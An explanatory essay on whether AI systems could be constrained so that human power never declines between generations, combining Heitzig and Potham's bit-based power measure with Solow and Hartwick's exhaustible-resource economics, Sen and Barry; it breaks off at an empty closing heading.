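# Requiring that human power never decline from one generation to the next

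## What it means for human power never to fall

Economists have long asked how a society can use up its oil or copper without leaving later generations worse off. Their answers mostly concern consumption, the goods and services people enjoy. One can ask the same thing about control. If each generation ought to hand on at least as much control over its world as it had, what must an AI system do and avoid to respect that?

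Saying precisely what it means for human power never to fall requires a way to measure power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that reflects, roughly, how many different goals people could attain if they happened to have them. A person who can secure any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so ten bits amount to a free choice among 1,024 goals, and each further bit doubles that number. *Aggregate human power* (P) combines the power of all living humans at a given moment into one number, with most weight on those who have least. *Long-term human power* (L) combines present P with the values expected later. A *non-decline constraint* requires human power at each date to be at least as high as before.

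### Terms from economics and from AI

An *exhaustible resource* has a fixed stock that does not grow back, like an oil field. Its *rent* is what the owner earns from selling it, minus the cost of extracting it. *Capital* is the stock of lasting things that help produce other things, such as machines, buildings and, in a broad sense, skills and knowledge. For human power, the counterpart of capital is the *means of control*, the lasting assets that people's power depends on, such as skills, legal authority, ownership and the ability to inspect and stop machines. This is an analogy from economics, and Heitzig and Potham's formulas contain no separate stock of assets.

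A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a value for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.99 a year, a benefit a century away gets about 37 percent of the weight of the same benefit today. Farzin, in *Can an Exhaustible Resource Economy be Sustainable?*, studies an economy that depends entirely on a fixed stock of one resource, under a planner who maximises discounted wellbeing. For a common family of utility functions, consumption on the planner's best path falls for ever, at a rate equal to the discount rate divided by a number that expresses dislike of inequality between generations. In Farzin's example, the discount rate is 1 percent and that number is 2.5, so consumption falls by 0.4 percent a year. A slightly higher discount rate would make everyone living in the first two and a half centuries better off and everyone after them worse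 off. A planner who discounts may therefore choose decline deliberately, and a non-decline constraint rules that choice out.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. A *world model* is the AI system's account of which states are possible, what people and the system can do in each, and how probable each next state is. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state.

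In Heitzig and Potham's set-up, the AI system predicts how a person would behave given different goals and calculates how often they would succeed, without any beliefs about what anyone actually wants. The calculation includes the system's own policy, so its help counts as part of people's power. Someone who can get nearly everything done by asking an obedient machine therefore scores as powerful, at least while the machine keeps working and obeying.

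### From exhaustible resources to human power

The economic half of the idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that justice requires giving priority to the position of society's worst-off members. Rawls had strong reservations about extending this principle to relations between generations, but the economist Robert Solow did so.

 

Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, worked out what follows when a society judges each possible future by its worst-off generation. This criterion is called *maximin* because it maximises the minimum. Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, derived the *reinvestment rule*, under which a society invests the rents from using up an exhaustible resource in assets that last. As Farzin states the result, a closed economy with constant technology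 and constant population that follows the rule can keep its consumption constant for ever.

"Sustainability" became a political word in 1987 with *Our Common Future*, the report of the World Commission on Environment and Development, and many definitions followed. Pezzey (1992), in *Sustainable Development Concepts*, collected dozens of them for the World Bank and tried to restate them in ordinary economic terms. His standard definition is non-declining utility per head, with utility meaning wellbeing in a broad sense. He also observed that most such criteria are mathematical inequalities, which separate acceptable futures from unacceptable ones but do not determine which acceptable future to pick.

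That observation also applies to AI systems, where it distinguishes two uses of the same measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gave an AI system the aim of raising human power "softly", meaning that it favours the actions that score best without always taking the top one. In their small simulated grid, a person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot did not know this goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, because opening the door let the person reach more squares.

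Their 2026 paper keeps the soft maximisation and mentions an alternative in a single sentence. An AI system could pursue some other aim, under the constraint that L must not decrease over time or must not fall below its starting value. They add that this "might however lead to an infeasible problem", and then analyse policies that depend on L alone. An appendix suggests a similar system that assists whoever it currently works for, so long as aggregate human power does not decrease in the long run. An action that meets this condition is *permissible*. Beyond these passages, very little literature connects Solow and Hartwick's economics with AI systems.

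A constraint requires less of a machine than an aim does. In the grid, a robot with only a non-decline constraint could leave the door locked, since the person would have as much power tomorrow as today. But the constraint is more than a ban on doing harm. The appendix describes the system as *preventing* a decrease, and human power can shrink while a machine does its job. For example, doctors at a hospital might pass every scan to an AI system and slowly forget how to read one. If nothing made up for the lost skill, a system under the constraint would have to act, perhaps by handing some scans back or by teaching.

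### Maximin, non-decline and a floor

"Later generations should not be worse off" can mean several things. Four possible paths of P, in bits, over four generations illustrate the differences. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Path | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Lowest level | Never falls | Never below 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
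| B | 10 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 9 | no | yes |
| C | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 9 | yes | yes |
| D | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no | yes |

Maximin ranks paths only by their lowest level, so A and D tie for highest, and B and C tie below them. A and C satisfy the non-decline constraint. B violates it by dropping from 10 to 9, and D by dropping from 12 to 10, although human power is never lower on D than on A. A *floor* is a fixed level below which human power may not fall, regardless of its earlier levels. All four paths satisfy a floor of 9.

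The difference is largely that non-decline depends on the order of the levels. If path C is reversed to 12, 11, 10, 9, its lowest level is still 9, so maximin ranks it the same as before and the floor still accepts it, but it now violates non-decline at every step. If the good generation on path D is moved to the end, giving 10, 10, 10, 12, the path no longer violates non-decline. Non-decline also sets no minimum level, so 1, 1, 1, 1 would satisfy it.

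Pezzey makes the same distinction between non-decline and a floor, calling them "sustainable" and "survivable". He objects that a floor permits an opulent present followed by a Spartan future, which in bits might look like 14, 14, 9, 9. He grants floors one advantage, which is that a minimum is easier to establish objectively. One can calculate how much food, shelter and clean water keeps people alive, whereas quality of life always involves value judgements. Power is probably similar, in that people could agree that they must be able to switch a machine off long before they agreed on a figure for everything they can do.

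Pezzey thinks strict equality between generations, which he takes to follow from maximin, has limited appeal. The present generation will live for some decades and may prefer a future that improves. Path C is such a future, but maximin ranks it below path A because its first generation starts one bit lower.

None of the three requirements is the same as maximizing total power across generations. The undiscounted totals are 40 for A, 47 for B, and 42 each for C and D, so someone who cared only about the sum would choose B and accept the dip in the second generation. With discounting, B still has the highest total if the discount factor per generation is above one half, D has the highest if it is below one half, and the two tie at exactly one half. A factor of one half is a rate of about 2.3 percent a year if a generation lasts thirty years. The non-decline constraint rejects both B and D.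 Unlike a plain discounted sum, L gives extra weight to periods of low power, but it too lets gains at one time make up for losses at another, so someone who wants human power never to fall has to require that separately.

Heitzig and Potham's two versions of the constraint differ in the level that future values of L must meet. If L may never decrease, that level rises with every gain, which makes it a *rolling reference*. If L may not fall below its starting value, the level is a *fixed reference*, set at one chosen date. For simplicity, the same distinction can be shown with P. Path D meets a fixed reference set at the first generation, which requires 10 bits throughout, but fails a rolling reference, which requires 12 bits from the second generation onward.

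### What has to stay level, and over what period

A rule of this kind also has to specify which quantity must not decline, and Farzin's economy shows how easy it is to choose the wrong one. The economy lives entirely on a finite stock, so consumption has to shrink. Yet if people have logarithmic utility, the *value* of the remaining stock stays constant forever, because its price rises exactly as fast as the stock runs down. A rule that protected the nation's wealth would be satisfied even as people consumed less each year. The same could happen with the means of control. Shares in AI companies might hold their price or rise while the shareholders' say in what the companies' systems do dwindles. That is a reason to place the constraint on power itself and not on the market value of the assets behind it.

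The length of the period being compared also matters. Pezzey treats sustainability criteria as long-term ones that don't apply to the business cycle, and suggests judging a generation by its wellbeing over a horizon of years rather than at a single moment. Elsewhere, Pezzey asks for non-declining utility "for millennia into the future". An AI system that compared P from one hour to the next would treat every power cut as a decline, and perhaps every surgical anaesthetic. Comparing P over lifetimes makes such dips negligible, but it also gives a real loss more time to become established before it is detected. L partly addresses this problem because it includes expected later values, so an irreversible step that harms grandchildren can lower L today, before P has changed.

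An AI system chooses an action rather than a whole path like A or D, and its world model assigns probabilities to what follows. Requiring that power never fall on any possible path would forbid nearly every action, so the requirement applies to expected power and allows some paths on which power falls.

Whether the constraint is worth having depends partly on whether an AI system can meet it at all, and Heitzig and Potham warn that it may be infeasible. In Farzin's economy, no policy can keep consumption both positive and steady forever. A stock of 1,000 units used at 10 a year is gone in a century, and using 5 a year only doubles the time. In Solow's and Hartwick's economies, consumption can be sustained because people can build machines to replace the dwindling resource. Whether human power can be sustained likewise depends largely on whether people can build new means of control as fast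 as more capable AI wears down the old ones.

The constraint might also keep human power low. A population with almost no power satisfies it as long as it doesn't lose any. And under a rolling reference, every gain becomes a new minimum, so an AI system that doubted an improvement would last might have reason not to bring it about.

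## How human power is measured and added up

The World Commission's 1987 report defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. Solow later replaced needs with living standards, so that each generation must leave the next whatever it takes to live at least as well and to provide for its own successors in the same way. In *Sustainable Development and Our Responsibilities*, the economist Amartya Sen finds both definitions too narrow. Someone may believe that people should save the spotted owl from extinction while admitting that its disappearance would not affect anyone's living standard. People have needs, but they also decide what to value and act on it. Sen would therefore sustain people's freedoms, including the freedom to meet their needs.

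Requiring that human power never decline applies Sen's *capability approach* to later generations. The approach judges people's situation by what they are really able to do and be, whether or not they do it. Heitzig and Potham name it as the inspiration for their measure of power.

The philosopher Brian Barry, in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, reached a similar answer by elimination. According to a university teacher's outline of the paper, sustainability means keeping up the value of some X, and Barry concludes that X is the opportunity to live well by whatever idea of a good life later people come to hold. He rejects the satisfaction of wants because people might come to be content with artificial lawns, plastic trees and electronic birdsong, and he thinks something horrible would have happened to such people. He also rejects the chance of a good life as the present generation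 imagines one, because people need to form their own idea of a good life. Nobody can know later people's ideas in detail, so the present generation has to leave conditions that suit a wide range of them. It can fail to do so because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the living have permanent power over people not yet born and can reduce their options to an inadequate range.

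The plastic trees argument is stronger where machines can influence what people want. An AI system that could shape wants could keep everyone satisfied while their options shrank. A measure of power over *possible* goals would show this decline, but a measure of satisfaction would not. Heitzig and Potham's measure of such power gives all goals equal weight, whereas Barry gives priority to vital interests such as food, housing and health care, and thinks that later people must have access to unspoiled nature. On their measure, if a forest disappears, so does every goal that involves it, but enough new goals involving plastic trees would make up the loss.

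One objection is that people may never use their power, or may use it to do harm. On unused power, Barry replies that a generation owes its successors the possibility of living as well as it did. If the successors fail to realise that possibility, or go on a spree that impoverishes the generation after them, the responsibility is theirs. A non-decline constraint is stricter, since an AI system under it would have to prevent the spree or make up for the damage.

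Heitzig and Potham respond to the concern about misuse by arguing that harm usually destroys power, so their measure already counts it. They expect a robot that takes future power into account to give people dangerous things only if it estimates that they will most probably not hurt themselves, and to be even more reluctant if others could get hurt. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, they consider a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Someone with 100 attainable goals gains at most one more by having the pill, and has only one left after taking it. With a discount factor of 0.99, they calculate that the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million. This argument covers only harm that reduces human power, and cruelty to animals, for example, may not reduce it.

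### From single goals to one person's power

A *goal* here is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. *Goal-attainment capability* (C) is a number from 0 to 1 for each person and goal. It equals 1 once the person attains the goal. Until then, it equals the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ_h slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for each step it takes.

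Suppose someone wants a robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of waiting reduces C by 1 percent. If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 for each goal. If the robot asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, because the extra waiting lowers C more than the extra check raises it.

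C is based on six axioms. Among other things, they require that C depend only on the probabilities of what happens, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that it can be calculated one step at a time. Many formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

*Individual power* (I) adds up one person's capabilities over all possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

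Four axioms imply that power is measured by a sum over goals. All goals count alike, power rises with the attainability C of each goal, goals out of reach change nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their ranking. Under a fifth axiom, reliability is preferred, so shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Heitzig and Potham also require that a delay which multiplies every C by the same factor not change the ranking of situations. To meet all six conditions, the terms in the sum must be C^ζ with ζ above 1. The logarithm follows from a seventh condition, that a person's power in two unconnected games is the sum of their power in each.

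The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit whatever ζ is. Suppose instead that the person chooses between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all, and so can give any one outcome a probability of one half. This choice is worth 1 bit if ζ = 1 and 0 bits if ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for symmetry. If a person can pick any of *k* final outcomes at will, then I = log₂ *k*. If chance picks one of the *k* with equal probability whatever the person does, then I = −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2, as though nature had all the power that the person lacks. Negative values arise here because only final outcomes count as goals. Heitzig and Potham otherwise require every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal, and in that case I cannot fall below 0.

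Measured power depends heavily on the list of goals. A person who can have any of 1,024 breakfasts has 10 bits if each breakfast is a separate goal, and 0 bits if "breakfast" is the only goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated list could distort the measure, and suggest making every state of the world model a goal. The measure then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Comparing generations therefore requires the same list for both, or measured power would rise whenever someone drew finer distinctions.

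### Empowerment, an older measure

Earlier work on machines that empower people used a measure that does not involve goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the capacity of its actuation channel, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its current actions can transmit to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes it as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world.

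With a two-way switch that always works, empowerment and the measure I are both 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the person wants one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, while I falls to 0.85 bits with ζ = 1 and 0.70 bits with ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that I with ζ = 1 is never below empowerment if the person makes a single choice without mistakes and each outcome is one goal. Under the same conditions, they prove that I with larger ζ is never below a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

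Once people make mistakes, the inequality can fail, and a change that raises one measure can lower the other. Take a person who is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. On a menu of 19 options, they get what they want 53 percent of the time, so I is 2.4 bits with ζ = 2. On a menu of 200, they succeed 9 percent of the time and I falls to 0.75 bits, although their empowerment rises from 4.2 to 7.6. Heitzig and Potham show that 19 is about the best length for this person, so a robot that raises I would stop there, while one that raises empowerment would keep adding options. This difference matters a good deal for a constraint meant to last while AI systems grow more capable, because a system could raise people's empowerment by offering them thousands of services they have no hope of navigating.

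### From individuals to everyone

Aggregate human power (P) combines individual power as follows:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + 2^(−ξI₃) + …)

Each person contributes a term that shrinks as their power grows, so the sum measures powerlessness, and the minus sign makes P increase with power. The parameter ξ sets how strongly P is weighted towards people with little power. With ξ = 1, one person with 0 bits adds as much to the sum as 1,024 people with 10 bits each.

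The invented example below has two people and five goals, with ζ = 2.

| Goal | Ana's C | Ana's C² | Ben's C | Ben's C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a bakery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learn to sail | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Move to the coast | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Study law | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter parliament | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 4 | | 2 |
| Individual power (log₂ of the sum) | | 2 bits | | 1 bit |

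With ξ = 1, Ana contributes ¼ and Ben ½, so P = −log₂ ¾ = 0.42 bits. Suppose an AI system can help one of them by making that person's two uncertain goals certain. Helping Ana raises P to 0.51, while helping Ben raises it to 0.78. If Ana's power grew without limit, P would approach but never exceed Ben's 1 bit. If Ben lost that bit, his contribution alone would be 1, so P would be below zero however much Ana gained.

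Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of that last point. If one person loses their last bit of power, 2^ξ − 1 other people who each start with 1 bit cannot make up for the loss, however much power they gain. That means one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

The axioms for P resemble those for I. People count alike, P rises with each person's power, and a person whose power is the same in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. These conditions lead to a sum over people. The ranking must also stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits, as happens when a delay reduces every C by the same factor. Only linear and exponential functions meet this condition. Either of two further axioms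 then leaves 2^(−ξI) as the only candidate. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P. The second is that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started out equally powerful. The logarithm again comes from adding up unconnected games, this time for a single person.

### Adding up over time and chance

The next step starts from the *disempowerment score* D = 2^(−ηP), which halves whenever ηP rises by one bit, so lower is better. For a single possible future, Heitzig and Potham add up D over time, with a discount factor γ_r for the robot, and take the logarithm:

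T = −log₂ (D₀ + γ_r D₁ + γ_r² D₂ + …)

Long-term human power (L) then averages over possible futures. A further parameter, ρ, can make the robot more averse to uncertainty. In the simplest case, ρ = 1, L is minus the logarithm of the *expected* discounted sum of D. This is also the only case in which one can calculate L step by step from the present score and the values of L in the next states.

The axioms narrow the choice of formula less here than they did for I and P. For combining P over time, they allow a plain discounted sum, a formula that favours uneven paths, or one that favours even paths. They leave the same three-way choice for uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham pick the formulas that favour even paths and predictable futures because they want the robot to have those incentives, but someone could accept every axiom and still choose differently.

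Two generations with equal weight, one with 0 bits and one with 2, illustrate the effect of η. Their average is 1 bit. With η = 1, their scores are 1 and ¼, which average 0.625, the score of a steady 0.68 bits. With η = 3, the pair is worth only a steady 0.33 bits. As η grows without limit, only the worst generation counts, as in Solow's maximin. When ρ = 1, the same arithmetic applies to a single generation with an even chance of 0 or 2 bits, so η governs attitudes to risk as well as to inequality over time.

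L and P are on different scales. If P stayed constant forever, the discounted sum would be D/(1 − γ_r), and L would be ηP + log₂(1 − γ_r). With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, L would be 6.6 bits below P even though P had not declined. A test that compares L with P has to correct for this gap.

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people first and then over time, mainly for practical reasons. One is that this order gives a value of P for each moment, which is needed to compare generations, or humanity with AI systems. They could instead have added up each person's power over a lifetime and then combined the lifetimes. Economists who study growth and climate usually also combine people first.

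### What happens when the population changes

Combining people first also brings in a difficulty that neither of their papers works out. If N people all have the same power I, the sum contains N equal terms, and

P = −log₂ (N × 2^(−ξI)) = ξI − log₂ N

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit, even if every person has as much power as before. Growth from one billion to eight billion people is three doublings, so it lowers P by three bits. With ξ = 1, everyone would need eight times as many attainable goals to keep P constant. Under a non-decline constraint, an AI system would count every birth as a loss and have a reason to discourage births.

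Deaths have the opposite effect. If Ben dies and drops out of the sum, P rises from 0.42 bits to 2. If Ana dies as well, the sum is empty and P is infinite, so a planet without people gets the best possible score. While some people remain, each death would raise P and so allow the system to let the survivors lose some power.

One remedy is to keep the dead in the sum. Heitzig and Potham do something similar in their pill example, where they still count a person in a permanent coma, at 0 bits. If Ben stays in the sum at 0 bits after his death, P falls from 0.42 to −0.32, as it should.

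This remedy fails badly over several generations, though. Suppose each generation has N people with 10 bits each, and ξ = 1. P for the first generation is 10 − log₂ N. Once they have died and N others have replaced them, the dead contribute N to the sum and the living only N/1,024. P has dropped by about 10 bits, although everyone alive has as much power as their parents had. When the second generation has died too, P drops by another bit. Ordinary deaths would therefore break a non-decline constraint, so an AI system could hardly meet it. One compromise is to keep people who die early in the sum only for the years they would otherwise have lived. The world model would then need an estimate of those years that the system's own actions could not influence.

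Averaging fixes a different part of the problem by keeping population growth from lowering the measure as long as individual power holds up. Dividing the sum by N before taking the logarithm gives P + log₂ N, which equals ξI for equally powerful people. When the population is constant, the average and the sum always rank situations in the same order, so averaging changes nothing else.

But averaging still rewards the removal of the weak. Ana and Ben have an average term of ⅜, or 1.42 bits. Removing Ben raises the figure to 2 bits, while removing Ana lowers it to 1. The average also violates the axiom about people with unlimited power. If Ben lived alone, he would have 1 bit. Adding an all-powerful neighbour would halve the average term and raise the figure to 2 bits, though Ben would be no better off. An average would therefore also need the rule about early deaths, and a population of mostly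 powerless people could score better just because a few very powerful people had joined it.

Another option is to follow Barry's treatment of population size. He holds that a generation owes its successors equal opportunity on the assumption that their population will be no larger than today's. If they choose to have a larger one, they bear the consequences. A constraint based on this view would measure how much power a population of today's size could have, and would ignore any later crowding. This seems the closest fit to the idea of handing on as much control as one received, since it holds each generation responsible for what it leaves and not for how many children later generations have. One weakness, which the outline of Barry's paper mentions briefly, is that people also inherit the size of their population.

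In their only sentence on these issues, Heitzig and Potham write that problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large contexts, much as they do in welfare theory. In 2025, they had written only that such problems "might arise, just like with any other alignment approach". Who counts as human is as serious a question as how to treat births and deaths, because leaving a person off the list raises P exactly as a death does.

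### The gridworld experiment

The only experiment in the two papers, the grid with the locked door, has one robot and one human, so it cannot test any of this. Heitzig and Potham used a simple learning method that keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. The program first learned how a person would behave when trying to reach each open cell. The robot then learned which of its actions gave that person more power, with every open cell as a possible goal. They set ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and both discount factors to 0.99.

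The experiment had only one person, so it did not test any of the parts of the measure that deal with populations. The sum over people had a single term, no one's power could come at another's expense, and ξ and η mattered only through their product. Because N was always 1, summing over people and averaging over them would have produced the same robot behavior. The experiment also did not include one generation succeeding another on the grid.

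The evidence is thin even for one person and one door. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept. Their 2026 paper adds no further experiments. In it, they leave methods for large world models to a follow-up and call an assessment in large environments with many agents and real people "crucially needed".

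## Solow's maximin criterion

After assigning a number to each generation's power, a society still needs a rule for comparing sequences of these numbers. Maximin ranks each sequence by its lowest number. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007) point out in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* that maximin allows no trade-offs, so no gain to other generations can make up for a loss to the worst-off. Solow applied maximin to consumption in a model small enough to solve exactly.

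### An economy with one exhaustible resource

Yearly output Q depends on the capital stock K and on the amount R of the resource that people use that year:

Q = K^α R^β

The exponents α and β are positive and add up to at most 1. One percent more capital raises output by about α percent, and one percent more of the resource raises it by about β percent. Output is zero if either input is missing. Population and technology are constant, and capital never wears out. Each year people consume part of the output and add the rest to the capital stock. Their use of the resource over all time cannot exceed the initial stock S.

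In this economy, maximin leads to the same consumption for every generation, although the criterion does not mention equality. Suppose one generation consumes more than the worst-off one. If the richer generation comes first, it can consume less and invest the difference, which gives everyone after it a little more. If it comes later, the generations before it can invest less and consume more, leaving it a smaller inheritance. Either change raises the lowest level of consumption, so a path with unequal consumption cannot be the best one.

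This argument relies on being able to move consumption between generations in both directions. *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (Mitra, Asheim and colleagues, 2012) describes a regularity condition that guarantees part of this. Under the condition, a society can turn a cut in consumption during some period into a uniform increase for everyone afterwards, and every maximin path gives all generations equal consumption and wastes nothing. Where people cannot make such transfers, a lucky generation may stay richer than the rest, and maximin permits this.

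### The highest constant level

Because the resource stock is finite, resource use must dwindle, so constant consumption requires capital to grow without limit. Mitra and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Average resource use approaches zero over longer and longer periods, so if capital stayed below some ceiling, average output would eventually fall too low to cover consumption.

What matters, then, is how much of the resource it takes to build capital while consumption stays at a constant level C. With a given amount of capital, new capital per unit of resource is

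(K^α R^β − C) / R

Very slow extraction leaves nothing to invest after consumption, and very fast extraction runs into diminishing returns. The ratio of investment to extraction is highest when investment is βQ and consumption is (1 − β)Q, which is also the split that Hartwick's reinvestment rule prescribes. Since consumption is constant, output Q must be constant too.

Keeping Q constant takes R = Q^(1/β) K^(−α/β) of the resource each year. Dividing this by yearly investment, βQ, gives the amount of the resource that one more unit of capital costs:

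Q^((1−β)/β) K^(−α/β) / β

The cost falls as capital grows. Added up from the starting capital to infinity, it has a finite total only if α is greater than β. That is the condition Solow found for sustaining any positive level of consumption. If the total equals S, the resource lasts forever with nothing left over, and solving for Q gives

Q = [(α−β)S]^(β/(1−β)) · K^((α−β)/(1−β))

where K is now the starting capital. No other path can do better, because at every level of capital this one gets the most new capital out of each unit of the resource.

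As an invented example, let α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and K = S = 100. Output is then about 3.88 a year, of which people consume 3.49 and invest 0.39.

| Year | Capital | Resource left | Yearly resource use | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.78 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 139 | 52 | 0.29 | 3.49 |
| 258 | 200 | 25 | 0.097 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 488 | 4.2 | 0.0067 | 3.49 |

The first doubling of capital uses 75 units of the resource. The second takes twice as long but needs only an eighth as much per year, so it uses a quarter as much as the first, or 18.75 units. The third uses about 4.7, and the endless series of doublings uses 100 units in total. If α and β were equal, every doubling would use the same amount, and any finite stock would run out.

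If the exponents were swapped, so that α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, each doubling of capital would use about 1.6 times as much of the resource as the one before. With the same starting stocks and the same way of dividing output, a consumption of 1 would exhaust the resource after about 155 years. Halving consumption to 0.5 would extend this to about 2,000 years, but no positive level of consumption could be sustained forever.

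Even where α exceeds β, consumption stays constant only if society aims for it. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long point out that a planner who maximises discounted utility in such an economy lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, however small the discount rate. This decline is more troubling than the one in Farzin's economy, which was unavoidable.

The condition α > β also depends on the multiplicative form of the output formula. The *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is exactly 1 in this formula. If it is constant and below 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit, so a finite stock yields only a finite total of output and no positive level of consumption can last forever. If it is constant and above 1, people can produce without the resource altogether. Solow therefore concentrated on the case where it equals 1. For human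 power, it is similarly unknown how well new means of control, such as better inspection tools, can replace skills that people have lost.

### Three separate problems

Mitra and colleagues ask separately whether a society can sustain any positive level of consumption forever, whether there is a highest level it can sustain, and whether keeping consumption at that level is *efficient*, meaning that no generation could have more without another having less. In the simple model, where output is K^α R^β and α is greater than β, the answer to all three is yes.

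If α is smaller than β, consumption on every path reaches zero or comes arbitrarily close to it, so maximin ranks all paths equally. For example, a society that used up its whole stock in a decade would rank no lower than one that made it last ten thousand years.

The same could happen with human power. Suppose growing AI capability were bound to bring everyone down to 0 bits eventually. An AI system guided only by maximin would then have no reason to delay the loss. Someone who values the delay needs a different criterion, or at least a second one to break ties.

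There may be no highest sustainable level of consumption, even when some positive levels are sustainable. In an example by Mitra and colleagues, output is K + R, and the economy starts with one unit of capital and one of the resource. It can sustain any consumption below 2. To get close to 2, people have to extract the resource in a very short burst and turn it into capital. A shorter burst gets them closer, but extraction always takes some time, so they never reach 2 and no path is best. Mitra and colleagues prove that a best path exists if production needs both inputs, the resource has diminishing returns, and some standard assumptions hold.

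Maximin alone doesn't guarantee efficiency, because it can rank a wasteful path equal to an efficient one when the waste doesn't affect the worst-off. Mitra and colleagues can show that the best constant path is efficient if the resource is "important" in a technical sense, but not under their weaker assumptions alone.

Whether a society can sustain a positive level of consumption also matters to people who reject maximin. If it cannot, undiscounted utilitarianism has no best path, and some other criteria for sustainability rank all paths as equally bad. Mitra and colleagues cite the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1965 warning that people who adopt ethical principles without checking what is feasible may "search for a nonexistent optimum". Heitzig and Potham raise the same concern when they remark that a constraint on human power may be infeasible.

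### A growing population

In this model, no positive level of consumption per head can be sustained if population grows at a constant percentage rate. Suppose that population and labour both grow by 1 percent a year, and that labour has an exponent of 0.6 in the output formula. Output must then grow by 1 percent a year to keep consumption per head constant. Labour growth contributes 0.6 percentage points. Resource use must shrink in the long run, which lowers output growth, so capital must contribute more than 0.4 points. With an exponent of 0.3, capital would have to grow by more than 1.33 percent a year. But people build capital out of output, so it cannot grow faster than output forever.

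A lower percentage rate of population growth only postpones the problem, but growth can be harmless if the rate keeps falling. With the same exponents, a short calculation shows that some constant level per head is sustainable even if the population gains the same number of people every year forever, because that number is a shrinking percentage of the total.

P falls by one bit each time the population doubles. At 1 percent growth a year, the population doubles about every seventy years, so if ξ = 1, everyone would need one more bit of individual power over that time to keep P from declining.

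### Rawls on saving for later generations

Economists often call maximin between generations "Rawlsian", but Rawls thought it gave the wrong answer about saving. In an economy with no exhaustible resource, population growth or technical progress, a first generation that saves benefits its successors and becomes the worst-off, so maximin rules out saving. It also rules out running down capital, because later generations would then be the worst-off. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* therefore gives the "just" rate of saving under this criterion as zero.

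Rawls objected that unmodified maximin would entail "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances" (quoted in Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long). He found this unacceptable, especially for very poor countries with little capital, and wanted saving even if the first generation was the least fortunate. In place of maximin he proposed a *just savings principle*, under which people balance what they feel they can reasonably ask of their parents against what they are prepared to do for their children. He deliberately left the principle vague and did not specify a rate of saving.

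One reply is that zero saving follows only from special assumptions. People in Solow's economy do save, to make up for the shrinking resource. In the example above, they invest 0.39 every year. But this answers only half of the objection, because after a thousand years of saving they have almost five times as much capital and still consume exactly what their ancestors did.

Phelps and Riley (1978) dropped the assumption that generations do not overlap. In their model, as the HET Website summarises it, people who save when young can receive part of the benefit when they are old. They therefore give up less by saving, and the best saving rate is not necessarily zero.

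What maximin requires also depends on what counts as being well off. Rawls assumed that people care about their descendants. If parents are better off when their children have better prospects, some saving can raise the parents' own well-being, and maximin may require it. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long exclude this effect by taking utility to mean a person's own standard of living. They respond to Rawls by changing the criterion, adding a discounted sum of everyone's utility to the utility of the worst-off generation.

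Rawls's objection also applies to a non-decline constraint on P. If people with 10 bits of power gave up one bit for a while to build institutions that would later give their grandchildren 12, the constraint would forbid the sacrifice because P would fall at first. A constraint on long-term power L could permit it, since L includes the grandchildren's gain.

### Maximin as a limit of the power measure

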